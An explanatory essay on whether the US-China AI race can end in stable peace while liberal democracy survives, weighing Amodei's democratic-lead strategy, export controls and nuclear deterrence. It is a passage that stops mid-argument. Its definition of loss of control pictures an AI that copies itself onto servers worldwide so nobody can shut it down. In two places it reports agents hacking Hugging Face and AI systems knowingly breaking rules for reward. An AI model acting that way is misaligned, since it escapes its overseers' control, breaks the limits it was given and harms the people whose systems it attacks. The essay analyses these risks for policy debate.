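# Whether the AI security race can lead to a stable peace, and whether liberal democracy would survive it

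## What the question asks, and the ideas needed to answer it

The United States and China lead the development of artificial intelligence, and both governments treat it as a source of economic, military and diplomatic power. Many officials and analysts call their competition a race, and compare it with the nuclear arms race or the race to the Moon. Much of the anxiety about this race concerns advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most cognitive work. Writers who need a finer distinction use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for AI at about the human level and "superintelligence" for AI far above it. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 AI researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that the predicted dates have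 quickly moved earlier since then, and that many experts now expect AGI within a decade.

People who argue about how the AI security race will end often treat two questions as one. The first is whether it can end in a stable peace, in which no major power expects to gain by attacking another, and which survives crises and changes of leader. The second is whether liberal-democratic values will survive inside states. These values are free elections, individual rights, the rule of law, and civilian government that citizens can hold to account and remove.

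### Peace and freedom can come apart

Four imagined cases, all set a few decades from now, give the possible combinations.

- The United States, its allies and China limit military AI and can check one another's compliance. No government sees anything to gain from an attack. Voters in Washington, Tokyo and Berlin still throw out governments they dislike, and courts still overrule the ones in office. This is a free peace.
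- One government gets so far ahead in AI that it can disarm or intimidate every other. Wars stop because resistance is hopeless, and that government answers to nobody. This is a peace policed by autocracy.
- The democracies keep their elections and courts, but every few years a new AI system or a scare over Taiwan puts nuclear forces on alert. Free states live in recurring crisis, much as they did in the years around the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.
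- Emergency powers adopted in one such crisis never lapse, governments on both sides watch their own citizens closely, and the crises continue anyway. There is neither peace nor freedom.

The definition of a stable peaceful order doesn't specify who governs, so an autocratic peace satisfies it. The autocrat could be American rather than Chinese. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home. Supporters of a strategy usually want to show that liberal democracy would survive it, so they need to argue for that as well as for peace.

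People also rank the two middle cases differently, and this affects which risks they will accept. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which treated defeat by an adversary as worse than the risk of nuclear war. They fear that officials who reason the same way about AI would tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of it altogether to avoid falling behind.

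### Four concepts

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, so they respond in kind. Suppose the United States builds an AI to find flaws in its own military software. Chinese planners notice that the same AI could find flaws in theirs, so they build one too. Both states can end up worse off than before, even if neither wants a conflict and each has good reasons for every step.

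Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to attack by making an attack look worse than holding back. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist Karl Mueller distinguishes deterrence by denial, where the attack looks likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, where it looks likely to bring retaliation. A state that buries its data centres relies on denial, and one that threatens to launch missiles in response to any strike on them relies on punishment. Punishment works badly against covert sabotage, since the victim may not know whom to punish. Mueller also stresses that deterrence depends on what leaders believe about a technology, whether or not they are right.

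A decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on every rival. A state would have one if its AI could locate and destroy all of a rival's missile submarines and mobile launchers before the rival could use them. A large lead in an important weapon is not enough. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it could not dictate terms to the Soviet Union.

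Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of everyone responsible for them and nobody can correct them. One example would be an AI that copied itself onto servers around the world and that neither its developer nor any government could shut down. A smaller warning came in 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of the incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward.

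Loss of control does not fit any of the four cases above, because in all of them some human government is still in charge. It also changes the value of a decisive strategic advantage, since a state that reached superintelligence first but could not control it would gain nothing.

### Whether there is a race, and for what

American officials describe AI development as a race that somebody will win. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration wrote that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance". In September 2026 Donald Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects similar statements from both parties. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has warned that a country that falls behind China on AI will fall behind everywhere. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wants the armed forces to accept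 that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI whose goals do not quite match those of its users.

The most concrete proposal came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to monitor how trade with China affects U.S. security. In 2024 it recommended a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI and modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb.

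Such talk is better evidence of how the US government sees the competition than of what it is doing. Rendall and colleagues note that it has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls and let Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government set on reaching AGI first would be unlikely to sell its rival the chips to compete. The word "superintelligence" can also mislead. In November 2026, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that his country was "proud to be the world leader in superintelligence". But VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation* explains that "super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI, so the boast is not evidence of a state project to build AI far above the human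 level. American companies, rather than the government, openly aim at AGI.

China's intentions are harder to judge. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues concluded that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they do not find Chinese leaders publicly talking or acting as if they meant to reach superintelligence first. They also quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of a Chinese bid for lasting dominance through superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and firms associated with the United States.

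This evidence is only a lack of visible signs, and a secret programme would also leave none. Most of the sources they cite on China's aims date from 2025, and they acknowledge one piece of contrary evidence, an NBC report from October 2025 that people in China had begun to talk about superintelligence.

Still, specialists on China reach a similar view on other grounds. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming to achieve AGI. *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026) instead describes a push that runs from chips to applications. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is a little more guarded. It describes AGI as "moving up the priority list" in Beijing, but not as the fixed goal that it is in Silicon Valley, "at least not yet". Its finding about Beijing's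 priorities is more persuasive because CNAS is not complacent about China. CNAS also recommends that Washington rehearse how it might stop China from developing AGI, and prepare to steal the technology if China gets there first.

In July 2026, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026) reports that in September he told Trump at the White House that the two countries compete in AI but have more reasons to cooperate. On their own, these speeches are weak evidence that China wants to cooperate, because a country that trails at the frontier has good reason to ask the leader to share.

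Instructions to China's ministries are more informative. In October 2026, the Communist Party leadership and the State Council issued guidelines with 19 measures. According to VOA's summary, they call for AI throughout manufacturing and consumer products, technological self-reliance, and monitoring and emergency-response systems to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". They also discourage speculative or duplicative investment, which seems inconsistent with racing ahead regardless of the consequences.

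Spending also suggests that China is not racing at the American pace, though a shortage of chips may explain the gap. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to spend just over $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion between them in 2026 alone, an average of more than $160 billion each and about nine times Alibaba's annual rate. But the Review Commission's annual report of November 2026, as relayed in UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), attributes China's shortage of computing power mainly to American export restrictions. The Commission also found that the People's Liberation Army is actively seeking Nvidia's best chips, and that Chinese companies have used such chips remotely through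 data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere. The spending gap therefore does not show that China would hold back if it had the chips.

The question is difficult partly because "the race" is several contests at once. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* (2025), Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, and Jim Mitre of RAND separated five: a race to innovate, or the sprint for AGI; a race to bring AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies; a race to spread it through the economy; a race to supply the rest of the world with chips, data centres, models and standards; and a race to the bottom, in which both sides cut corners on safety and both can lose. They gave the United States a narrow lead in the sprint for AGI and thought its position in the others far more precarious.

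Evidence from 2026 shows China competing hard in the contests over the economy and world supply. *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes a cycle in which Chinese factories that use AI generate data that improves the AI. It warns that controls on the chips used for training may not stop China from building this kind of advantage. The same commission had called for a Manhattan Project for AGI less than two years earlier.

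In a November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes China's supply of open-weight models to the world, which anyone can download and run, as a deliberate strategy "to expand global dependence", backed by state policy and capital. Xi offers developing countries much the same thing, describing it as help with open-source AI. Both agree that the policy exists, though the committee has an interest in stressing the threat and Xi in stressing the generosity.

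Arbel and Tokson argue that these races have no finish line, because knowledge about AI leaks. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that a lead could last if AI systems began to improve themselves at an exponential rate, though they doubt that this will happen. The idea of a finish line depends mostly on that premise, which nobody has settled. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, by the historian Niall Ferguson (2026), still describes two "barely controlled" races, one between companies and one between superpowers, restrained only by money and physics. Ferguson can be right about the lack of control even if the superpowers have different goals.

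On balance, the United States and China are in a real and broad competition for power through AI. American companies are racing to AGI with their government's encouragement. The public evidence does not show the Chinese government doing the same, though some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also talk of reaching AGI.

American policy could help change this. Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of a race can create a security dilemma, in which each country sees the other's extra investment as proof of hostile intent. Rendall and colleagues likewise warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American narrative of a race takes hold. Any proposed route to peace therefore has to work both in the current competition and in the sprint to superintelligence that it might become.

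### The proposed routes to peace

Those who think the competition can end peacefully have three main proposals. Under a democratic-lead strategy, a coalition of democracies gets well ahead in AI and uses its lead to set the terms of peace. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls this an "entente". Under mutual deterrence, each power refrains from a bid for dominance because its rivals could punish or sabotage the attempt. Under agreed restraint, rivals keep competing but accept limits on the most dangerous work and find ways to check that the others comply.

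The objection from moral constraints is that democracies accept limits on weapons, surveillance and data use that their rivals reject, so they will either lose the competition or win it by giving up what they meant to defend.

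## Peace through a democratic lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the democratic-lead strategy its best-known early form in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 series of essays that includes a chapter headed "The Free World Must Prevail". According to the *Summary of Situational Awareness* on the Effective Altruism Forum, he expected AGI to speed up AI research so much that vastly superhuman systems would follow about a year later. Those systems would accelerate all of science and technology and give the state that controlled them a decisive strategic advantage. If that state was China, the result might be a totalitarian world regime that nobody could dislodge. In his view, the United States therefore had to build such systems first and guard its models much better, because a rival could erase its lead by stealing the files that make up a model.

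Aschenbrenner also suggested that the contest might end in a deal, which American leaders would offer China once it was clear that the United States would win. The United States would leave China's internal affairs alone and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of the technology. He thought China's leaders would agree because they would know they could not win.

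Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, from October 2024, laid out an "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority (the "stick") and offer a share in the benefits of AI (the "carrot") to countries that backed its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the hold-outs would become so isolated that they would be better off giving up the competition and taking the deal. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

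### How Amodei's position changed

Amodei returned to the subject four times in 2026. *The Adolescence of Technology*, which he published in January, has a darker tone and emphasizes containing autocracies and limiting their use of AI for repression. It ranks democracies with strong AI as the second greatest danger, after the Chinese Communist Party, and calls for firm limits on what they may do with AI at home.

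In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described the coalition in more detail. It would be a group of sovereign states with common standards, and would in time open to countries that are "less naturally aligned" but willing to meet those standards. Ideally, the whole world would join.

The largest change came in September, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. AI had begun to help build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had just hacked Hugging Face. He had seen no point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones, but he thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models. He also proposed that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could check compliance.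 In a second part, published on 30 November, he asked Congress for a legal speed limit on AI that builds AI.

He still wants democracies to keep the lead. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough* reports that the second part still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He has also wanted to deny China advanced chips throughout. Mostly, his purpose for the lead has changed. In 2024 it was a means of winning. By late 2026 it was also time that democracies could use to make AI safe, though months used for safety can't also be used to stay ahead.

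Every version of the strategy needs five things to go right. Democracies have to get ahead in AI, keep their lead, and turn it into military superiority. Other countries have to want what the coalition offers, and those left outside have to accept the result instead of fighting it. If each step had an 80 percent chance of success, independently of the others, the plan would have about a one in three chance of working.

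### How far ahead the democracies are

America's lead in AI models is a matter of months. Amodei wrote in a November essay that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a mocking report on the essay. Amodei has a stake in the question, because he sells AI and campaigns for tighter chip controls. But in January 2026 the research institute Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index of capability, found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023.

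The lead in chips is much larger. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* relays an estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will have 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. These figures compare only two companies, though, and Chinese laboratories also use chips that Huawei did not make. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China, and that this is equivalent to one to two years of progress.

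If that conversion is roughly right, Chinese models are closer than Chinese hardware should allow. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's explanation is that Chinese companies smuggle chips, rent American computing power in foreign data centres, and train models on the outputs of stronger ones (distillation). Anthropic has an interest in this explanation because it wants the government to act against all three practices. But the Review Commission found that Chinese companies used Nvidia chips remotely through Malaysia, which supports part of the explanation.

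A country can also lead in models without leading in AI generally. Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese plan that some observers call "fast follow". Under this plan, China accepts that its models will be a year or two behind while it spends perhaps a decade catching up in chip production. In the meantime, it puts the models it has into robots, drones and missile targeting faster than the United States does. If the plan works, China could have the stronger army despite its weaker models.

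So the democracies are ahead, but by a narrow margin in the part of AI that the strategy cares about most.

### What export controls have done, and how long the lead can last

The United States imposed its first sweeping chip controls on China in October 2022. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces them to a shift in American thinking over the previous year or two, from a general worry about the misuse of AI to a worry that authoritarian China might reach AGI first.

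The best evidence that the export controls matter is that China is weak in the resource they target. Chhabra (2025), a witness from Anthropic, told a Senate panel that AI leadership depends on energy, talent and computing power, and that China meaningfully lags only in computing power. China cannot yet make enough good AI chips at home, and the controls cover chipmaking equipment as well as chips. Amodei goes further and credits the controls with a major part in America's overall lead.

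Export controls have not stopped Chinese laboratories from following closely. When DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, many commentators concluded that the controls had failed. Amodei concluded that they had become "even more existentially important", in an essay he discussed with ChinaTalk. Both conclusions are possible, because nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be today if China could have bought any chip it wanted. Chip production provides better evidence than the models, which can't settle the question alone if a strong Chinese model counts as a reason for controls and a weak one counts as proof that they work.

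Washington has also applied the controls inconsistently, as the sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China show. Amodei asked for three bills on chips in his November essay, a request Zvi approves of in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic's two published scenarios for 2028 show how much it thinks depends on such laws. In one, the United States tightens the controls and disrupts distillation, and democracies set the rules for AI, while in the other the United States does nothing and Chinese companies catch up. So even the strategy's strongest supporters think the lead could disappear within about two years.

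How well export controls on chips protect a democratic lead depends heavily on when powerful AI arrives. Amodei argues that China is several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that powerful AI will probably arrive within those years. If he is right, the controls will restrict China's chip supply when powerful AI arrives. If powerful AI takes until the late 2030s, China may have its own chip industry by then, and the controls will have given it a strong reason to build one.

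In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. But the democracies' lead over China is six to 12 months, so a one-year delay would use up all of it if China kept its present pace. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he proposes slowing China too, through chip restrictions, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation.

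That could work in part. A country that keeps up by copying has less to copy when the leader slows down. Zvi argues that America's lead is larger than Amodei allows, especially when it comes to whether China would push the frontier much further by itself. If so, a few months of caution would carry little risk, but a year or two would still be a gamble unless China showed some matching restraint.

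### From a lead in models to military superiority

Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological edge over Iraq in 1991. Amodei wrote in June that a country three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. The present lead is six months to a year.

Turning a better model into a better military also takes time. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2025 that the Pentagon's largest weapons programmes would take almost 12 years on average to deliver even a first usable version. A nine-month lead in models can still matter despite these delays, because the rival has to build its weapons too. If both countries need the same time to get from a new model to a working system, the leader has its system nine months earlier. The lead in working systems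 is therefore the lead in models plus any difference in how fast the two sides can put them to use.

The table applies this to a nine-month lead. Apart from the 12 years, the figures are only illustrations.

| System | Leader's time to field it | Rival's time to field it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software for cyber operations | 3 months | 3 months | Leader has it 9 months earlier |
| Major weapon, equal speed | 144 months | 144 months | Leader has it 9 months earlier |
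| Major weapon, rival 10 percent faster | 144 months | 130 months | Rival has it about 5 months earlier |

A nine-month lead is more useful for technologies that can be deployed quickly. An army can copy a cyber tool onto every machine it owns in days and then use it for most of the nine months, but a shipyard might not finish one destroyer in that time. Even Replicator, the Pentagon's fast-track drone programme, had a target of 18 to 24 months to field several thousand drones, at least twice as long as the lead. The last row of the table shows how small an edge in manufacturing would cancel the lead altogether, and China has such an edge in many industries.

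A lead of this size therefore probably brings an advantage in hacking, intelligence and planning, and much less of one in ships, aircraft or missiles. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model becomes military domination, and why Amodei leaves out factories, energy, minerals, logistics and alliances.

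Supporters answer by pointing to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors. If it made AI research six times as fast, a six-month lead would contain as much progress as three years at today's pace, which is the gap in Amodei's comparison with the swordsmen. For a 12-month lead, a threefold speed-up would be enough. The rival would go through the same acceleration some months later, so the leader would have to use its advantage quickly to coerce or disable the rival. A rival that sees this coming has a motive to strike first.

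Seeking peace through a democratic lead also conflicts with Amodei's newer proposals. Recursive self-improvement could make a lead of months decisive, but he now wants Congress to slow it down. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic already bars each new frontier model from most research on later models for 14 days. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. He calls full recursive self-improvement, with no human involved, "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company. This seems sensible for safety, but a coalition that holds to it gives up the fastest route from a small lead to overwhelming superiority.

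Nuclear weapons also limit what the coalition could gain from a lead in AI. Amodei suspects that powerful AI might be able to defeat a nuclear deterrent. Unless it can, the coalition cannot use its lead to dictate terms to China.

### The offer to partners

Under Amodei's June plan, coalition members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely, use AI to defend one another, and spread its economic benefits, for instance by approving new medicines under common rules. In return, they would reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it.

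The United States also needs partners, because it can't make the best chips alone. TSMC, which manufactures them, is Taiwanese, and ASML, which makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, is Dutch. This gives Taiwan and the Netherlands some leverage over the terms of a bargain, which makes a fair one more likely than if Washington owned the whole supply chain.

Allies still have to trust the United States to keep supplying them with AI. In June 2026 a suspension of access for foreign nationals cut them off from Anthropic's strongest models. Such a restriction shuts out a Dutch engineer along with a Chinese one. A single suspension doesn't prove that the United States would treat allies this way for long, and there may be good security reasons to limit access to a dangerous model. But a government deciding whether to run its hospitals or air defences on American AI has to plan for losing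 access.

This makes China's rival offer more attractive. Once a country has downloaded an open-weight Chinese model, neither Beijing nor anyone else abroad can suspend it, although the model may be six to 12 months behind and may carry risks of its own. To compete, the coalition needs to give partners something similar, such as computing power on their own soil and a contractual right to use it. That would weaken the coalition's control over who has powerful AI. In January, Amodei himself listed non-democratic countries with large data centres as a danger, because their governments could seize the machines.

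If the coalition sets strict membership rules on repression, it will stay small and many developing countries will turn to China. Loosening the rules would let it grow, but it would no longer be a coalition of democracies in any useful sense. Amodei proposes starting with democracies and admitting other countries as they meet the standards. He does not say who would decide that a member no longer met them, or what would happen if that member were the United States.

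Countries in neither camp may lose influence. Kumari (2026) points out in *AI slow down*, an article in India's *Business Standard*, that if the United States and China dominate frontier AI, their decisions could shape how the rest of the world governs it. To countries in neither camp, an invitation to join on terms set in Washington may look much like an order.

### Whether the excluded would accept the result

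The political scientist G. John Ikenberry has the best-known theory of how a dominant state wins consent. His *After Victory* (2001) compares the settlements that followed the great wars ending in 1815, 1918 and 1945. A winner can dominate the others, leave them to their own affairs, or build an order that they accept. To build such an order, it has to join institutions that limit how it can use its power and give weaker states a say. The weaker states gain protection against being bullied or abandoned. The winner spends less on enforcing its will and gets rules that may still serve it after its power has declined. The United States did this after 1945 through NATO and the economic institutions founded at Bretton Woods.

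The precedent of 1945 supports the offer to partners better than it supports peace with China. The institutions of 1945 bound the United States to its allies and to Germany and Japan, which it had defeated and occupied. The Soviet Union stayed outside most of them, and peace with Moscow rested on deterrence and later on arms control. In an AI contest, China would be in the Soviet Union's position, undefeated and armed with nuclear weapons.

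Three autocracies, Russia, Austria and Prussia, joined Britain in the settlement of 1815. The four soon readmitted France, and the great powers avoided war with one another for almost 40 years. So a restrained peace doesn't require every member to be a democracy. But liberals living under autocracies suffered under it. Austria crushed a constitutional government in Naples in 1821, with the approval of Russia and Prussia. A deal like Aschenbrenner's, in which the United States promises not to interfere in China's internal affairs, could similarly harm Chinese dissidents.

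Self-binding also becomes less credible as the lead grows. Ikenberry thinks institutions restrain a powerful state because it would lose a lot by leaving them. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would lose almost nothing by leaving, because nobody could punish it. To reassure China, the coalition might admit foreign inspectors to its data centres, or leave China with enough AI to defend itself. The second option would mean giving up part of the military superiority that was supposed to get China to negotiate.

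China's leaders would also consider whether the United States has kept earlier promises. It left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, three years after joining it, even though international inspectors had found Iran in compliance. A promise of non-interference from one president might not bind the next.

Some supporters hope instead that the excluded countries will become democracies. This hope rests on the democratic peace, the finding that democracies rarely or never fight one another. The political scientist Michael Doyle set it out in 1983, having found that established liberal states had not gone to war with each other in about two centuries. He attributed this to elected governments' caution about war, free societies' respect for one another, and trade. But liberal states fought many wars against non-liberal ones, sometimes imprudently, and tended to assume that governments which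 oppress their own people must be aggressive abroad.

Sebastian Rosato's *The Flawed Logic of Democratic Peace Theory* (2003) challenged the explanation for why democracies rarely fight one another. He argued that if democracies respected one another, the United States would not have helped overthrow elected governments in Iran, Guatemala and Chile during the Cold War. He also doubted that voters reliably restrain their leaders, because democratic leaders who lost wars or suffered heavy casualties were no more likely to lose office than autocrats. He suggested that American power had kept the peace among democracies after 1945. Defenders of the theory reply that it predicts a tendency, which a few covert operations do not refute, and that Rosato's objections do not overturn the statistical pattern.

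Neither Doyle's view nor Rosato's gives much support to the democratic-lead strategy. If Doyle is right, a coalition of democracies could expect peace among its members, but not with an autocratic China, and its members might even be too quick to assume the worst of Beijing. To extend the peace to China, the coalition would have to change China's government, which the Communist Party would hardly accept as part of a bargain. If Rosato is right, peace within the coalition depends on American power and lasts only as long as the lead does.

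Those excluded from the coalition might still accept the result because they had no choice. That would be order imposed by force, and it would fit the definition of a stable peace only while the coalition stayed so far ahead that resistance was hopeless. No evidence on the present lead suggests that the coalition will stay that far ahead.

### Objections to the strategy as a whole

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, calls the plan "fundamentally flawed and against US national security interests" in *The AGI Entente Delusion* (2024). The plan assumes that whoever builds superintelligence first will control it. Tegmark sees no reason to believe this, because capabilities have advanced faster than methods of control. If nobody can control the system, every side loses the race, no matter who builds it first. He wants both governments to ban uncontrollable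 AI at home, out of self-interest, and compete over AI tools that people can control. Once both had banned it, they would share an interest in stopping everyone else from building it.

Supporters reply first that a lead helps with control, because a country well ahead can stop to fix problems without falling behind, while a country in a close race cannot. This was part of Aschenbrenner's case, and Amodei relies on it in his recent essays. Supporters also reply that control is achievable. In November Amodei wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Zvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or why he expects to notice in time if he is wrong.

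Tegmark's argument is stronger, at least for now. The Hugging Face attack shows that a leading company could not keep its agents within bounds. In principle, a lead gives developers time to work on safety, but the leader has to use it for that. American companies are only a few months apart, so each risks losing its place to another American company, even without competition from China. The weakness of Tegmark's alternative is that a government will ban a strategically valuable technology at home only if it is convinced that nobody can control it, and neither Washington nor Beijing has said it is convinced.

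Another objection is that reaching superintelligence first wouldn't end the contest. If knowledge about AI leaks, as Arbel and Tokson argue, the rival would get there some months later. To prevent this, the leader would have to stop the rival permanently, either by disabling its AI programme through sabotage or force or by coercing it into stopping. "Winning" would therefore mean an act of war or the threat of one. The online essay *Contain and verify* takes a similar view of what victory requires. In the discussion below it, its author urges people who want to race to recognise how hard it would be to end the competition, and not to mistake lesser successes for wins. The author adds that the capabilities needed for "winning" would also support cooperation. For example, a country that wanted to be sure its rival had stopped would need ways to inspect data centres and track chips, and both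 sides would need the same methods to check an agreement.

Supporters could answer that the race doesn't need an end point, since containment of the Soviet Union had none. The United States and its allies stayed ahead for four decades without disabling their rival, and the Soviet system collapsed from within. This is a good answer to the claim that only force can succeed. But the superpowers avoided a war with each other partly because each could destroy the other, and several crises nearly led to one. Supporters who rely on this precedent are no longer promising peace through superiority. Their strategy is more modest and more believable than the one Amodei described in 2024.

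Other critics reject the idea that only some states can be trusted with AI. The essay *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that *Situational Awareness* helps to create the dangerous world it claims to describe. It draws on the scholar Nathan Sears, who studied how governments handled threats to human survival in the 20th century. Sears concluded that governments failed to remove those threats when they treated them as matters of national defence rather than dangers to all humanity. A critic quoted in the forum post *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* complains that Amodei never discusses the security dilemma, and that hostility towards China makes the conflict he fears more likely.

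The criticism of Amodei is partly unfair, because his reasons for singling out China don't depend on calling one side good. China is second in AI, has an autocratic government, and already uses AI to watch and repress its own people, including the Uyghurs. He also sees democratic governments and AI companies, including his own, as dangers. The security dilemma explains conflict between states that mainly want safety. It explains less if one of them wants to dominate, and China's aims are hard to judge.

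But the critics are right that the plan doesn't account for how Beijing sees it. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, calling the September proposal an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in technology. A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), adds that people become less willing to cooperate against a common threat when they hear the other side described in hostile terms. The letter acknowledges that the study behind this claim looked at the public, not political leaders.

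Governments make agreements with adversaries they have insulted, so the language is probably a smaller obstacle than the policy. Amodei's September plan asks China to coordinate on safety with a coalition that is openly trying to deny it chips and keep it behind. China might agree if it feared losing control of AI more than falling behind, or if the coalition offered to relax the chip controls in exchange for limits that both sides could check. In the second case, the coalition would have to be willing to bargain away some of its lead.

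## Whether nuclear deterrence would survive advanced AI

Nuclear deterrence between great powers depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear first strike. A country with this ability can lose every conventional battle and still destroy some of the winner's cities, so nobody can safely invade it or force it to surrender. If retaliation stays possible, neither the US nor China can use an AI lead to dictate to the other, and deterrence will still limit how far the present peace can deteriorate. If AI makes retaliation impossible, the leading state could become "unrivalled in its capabilities to threaten, coerce and dominate its adversaries", as Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani said on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The hope that democracies can win the race outright and the fear that China will win it both depend on AI being able to defeat a nuclear deterrent.

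James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks AI can't overcome nuclear deterrence. In his chapter of the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, he points to North Korea, which has a tiny economy and a population 7 percent the size of America's. The United States has thousands more warheads, but it has not been able to depose the Kim regime or persuade it to give up its weapons programme. Before nuclear weapons, Fearon writes, an intense conflict between major powers was like a wrestling match, decided by size, strength and skill. Between nuclear powers it is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. AI that doubled America's economic output or perfected its drones would therefore help it much less against another nuclear power than in a conflict decided by strength.

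### Why a disarming strike is hard

To escape retaliation, a state would have to destroy its rival's nuclear forces before they could fire, or stop nearly all the weapons that survived. Fearon argues that the rival has many ways to preserve its ability to retaliate, even without AGI of its own.

A nuclear state can air-gap its command systems, which means disconnecting them from other networks, and protect the remaining radio links with encryption and printed tables of random codes. It can also use decoys as false targets and make choices at random. If a commander picks a route by tossing a coin in a closed room, no AI outside the room has the information to predict the result. If AI made submarines easy to find at sea, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, an idea Fearon credits to Andrew Lim.

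Better missile defence would push states towards other ways of delivering nuclear weapons. They could smuggle small nuclear devices into a rival's cities or release underwater drones near its ports. Russia has already worked on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worries about American missile defences.

The attacker also can't rehearse a disarming strike. It happens once, depends on thousands of uncertain steps, and has to work against an enemy who is trying to stop it, whereas the operators of an air traffic system can correct its faults day by day. An AI could simulate the strike a million times without learning whether its assumptions about the enemy were right.

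One of these countermeasures, hiding bombs in foreign cities, might preserve deterrence, but thieves could find the bombs. Fearon accepts that efforts to restore deterrence could create new dangers, so the world could be less safe than before even if deterrence survived.

Edward Geist's 2023 book *Deterrence under uncertainty* makes a more technical argument about sensor fusion, which combines satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and other data into one picture of where the enemy's forces are. Lin (2025), in a review with the same title, explains why more data might not produce a reliable picture. Some of the data will be wrong because of a faulty sensor or deception. Analysts need a theory of which data to ignore, and they can't get it from the data alone.

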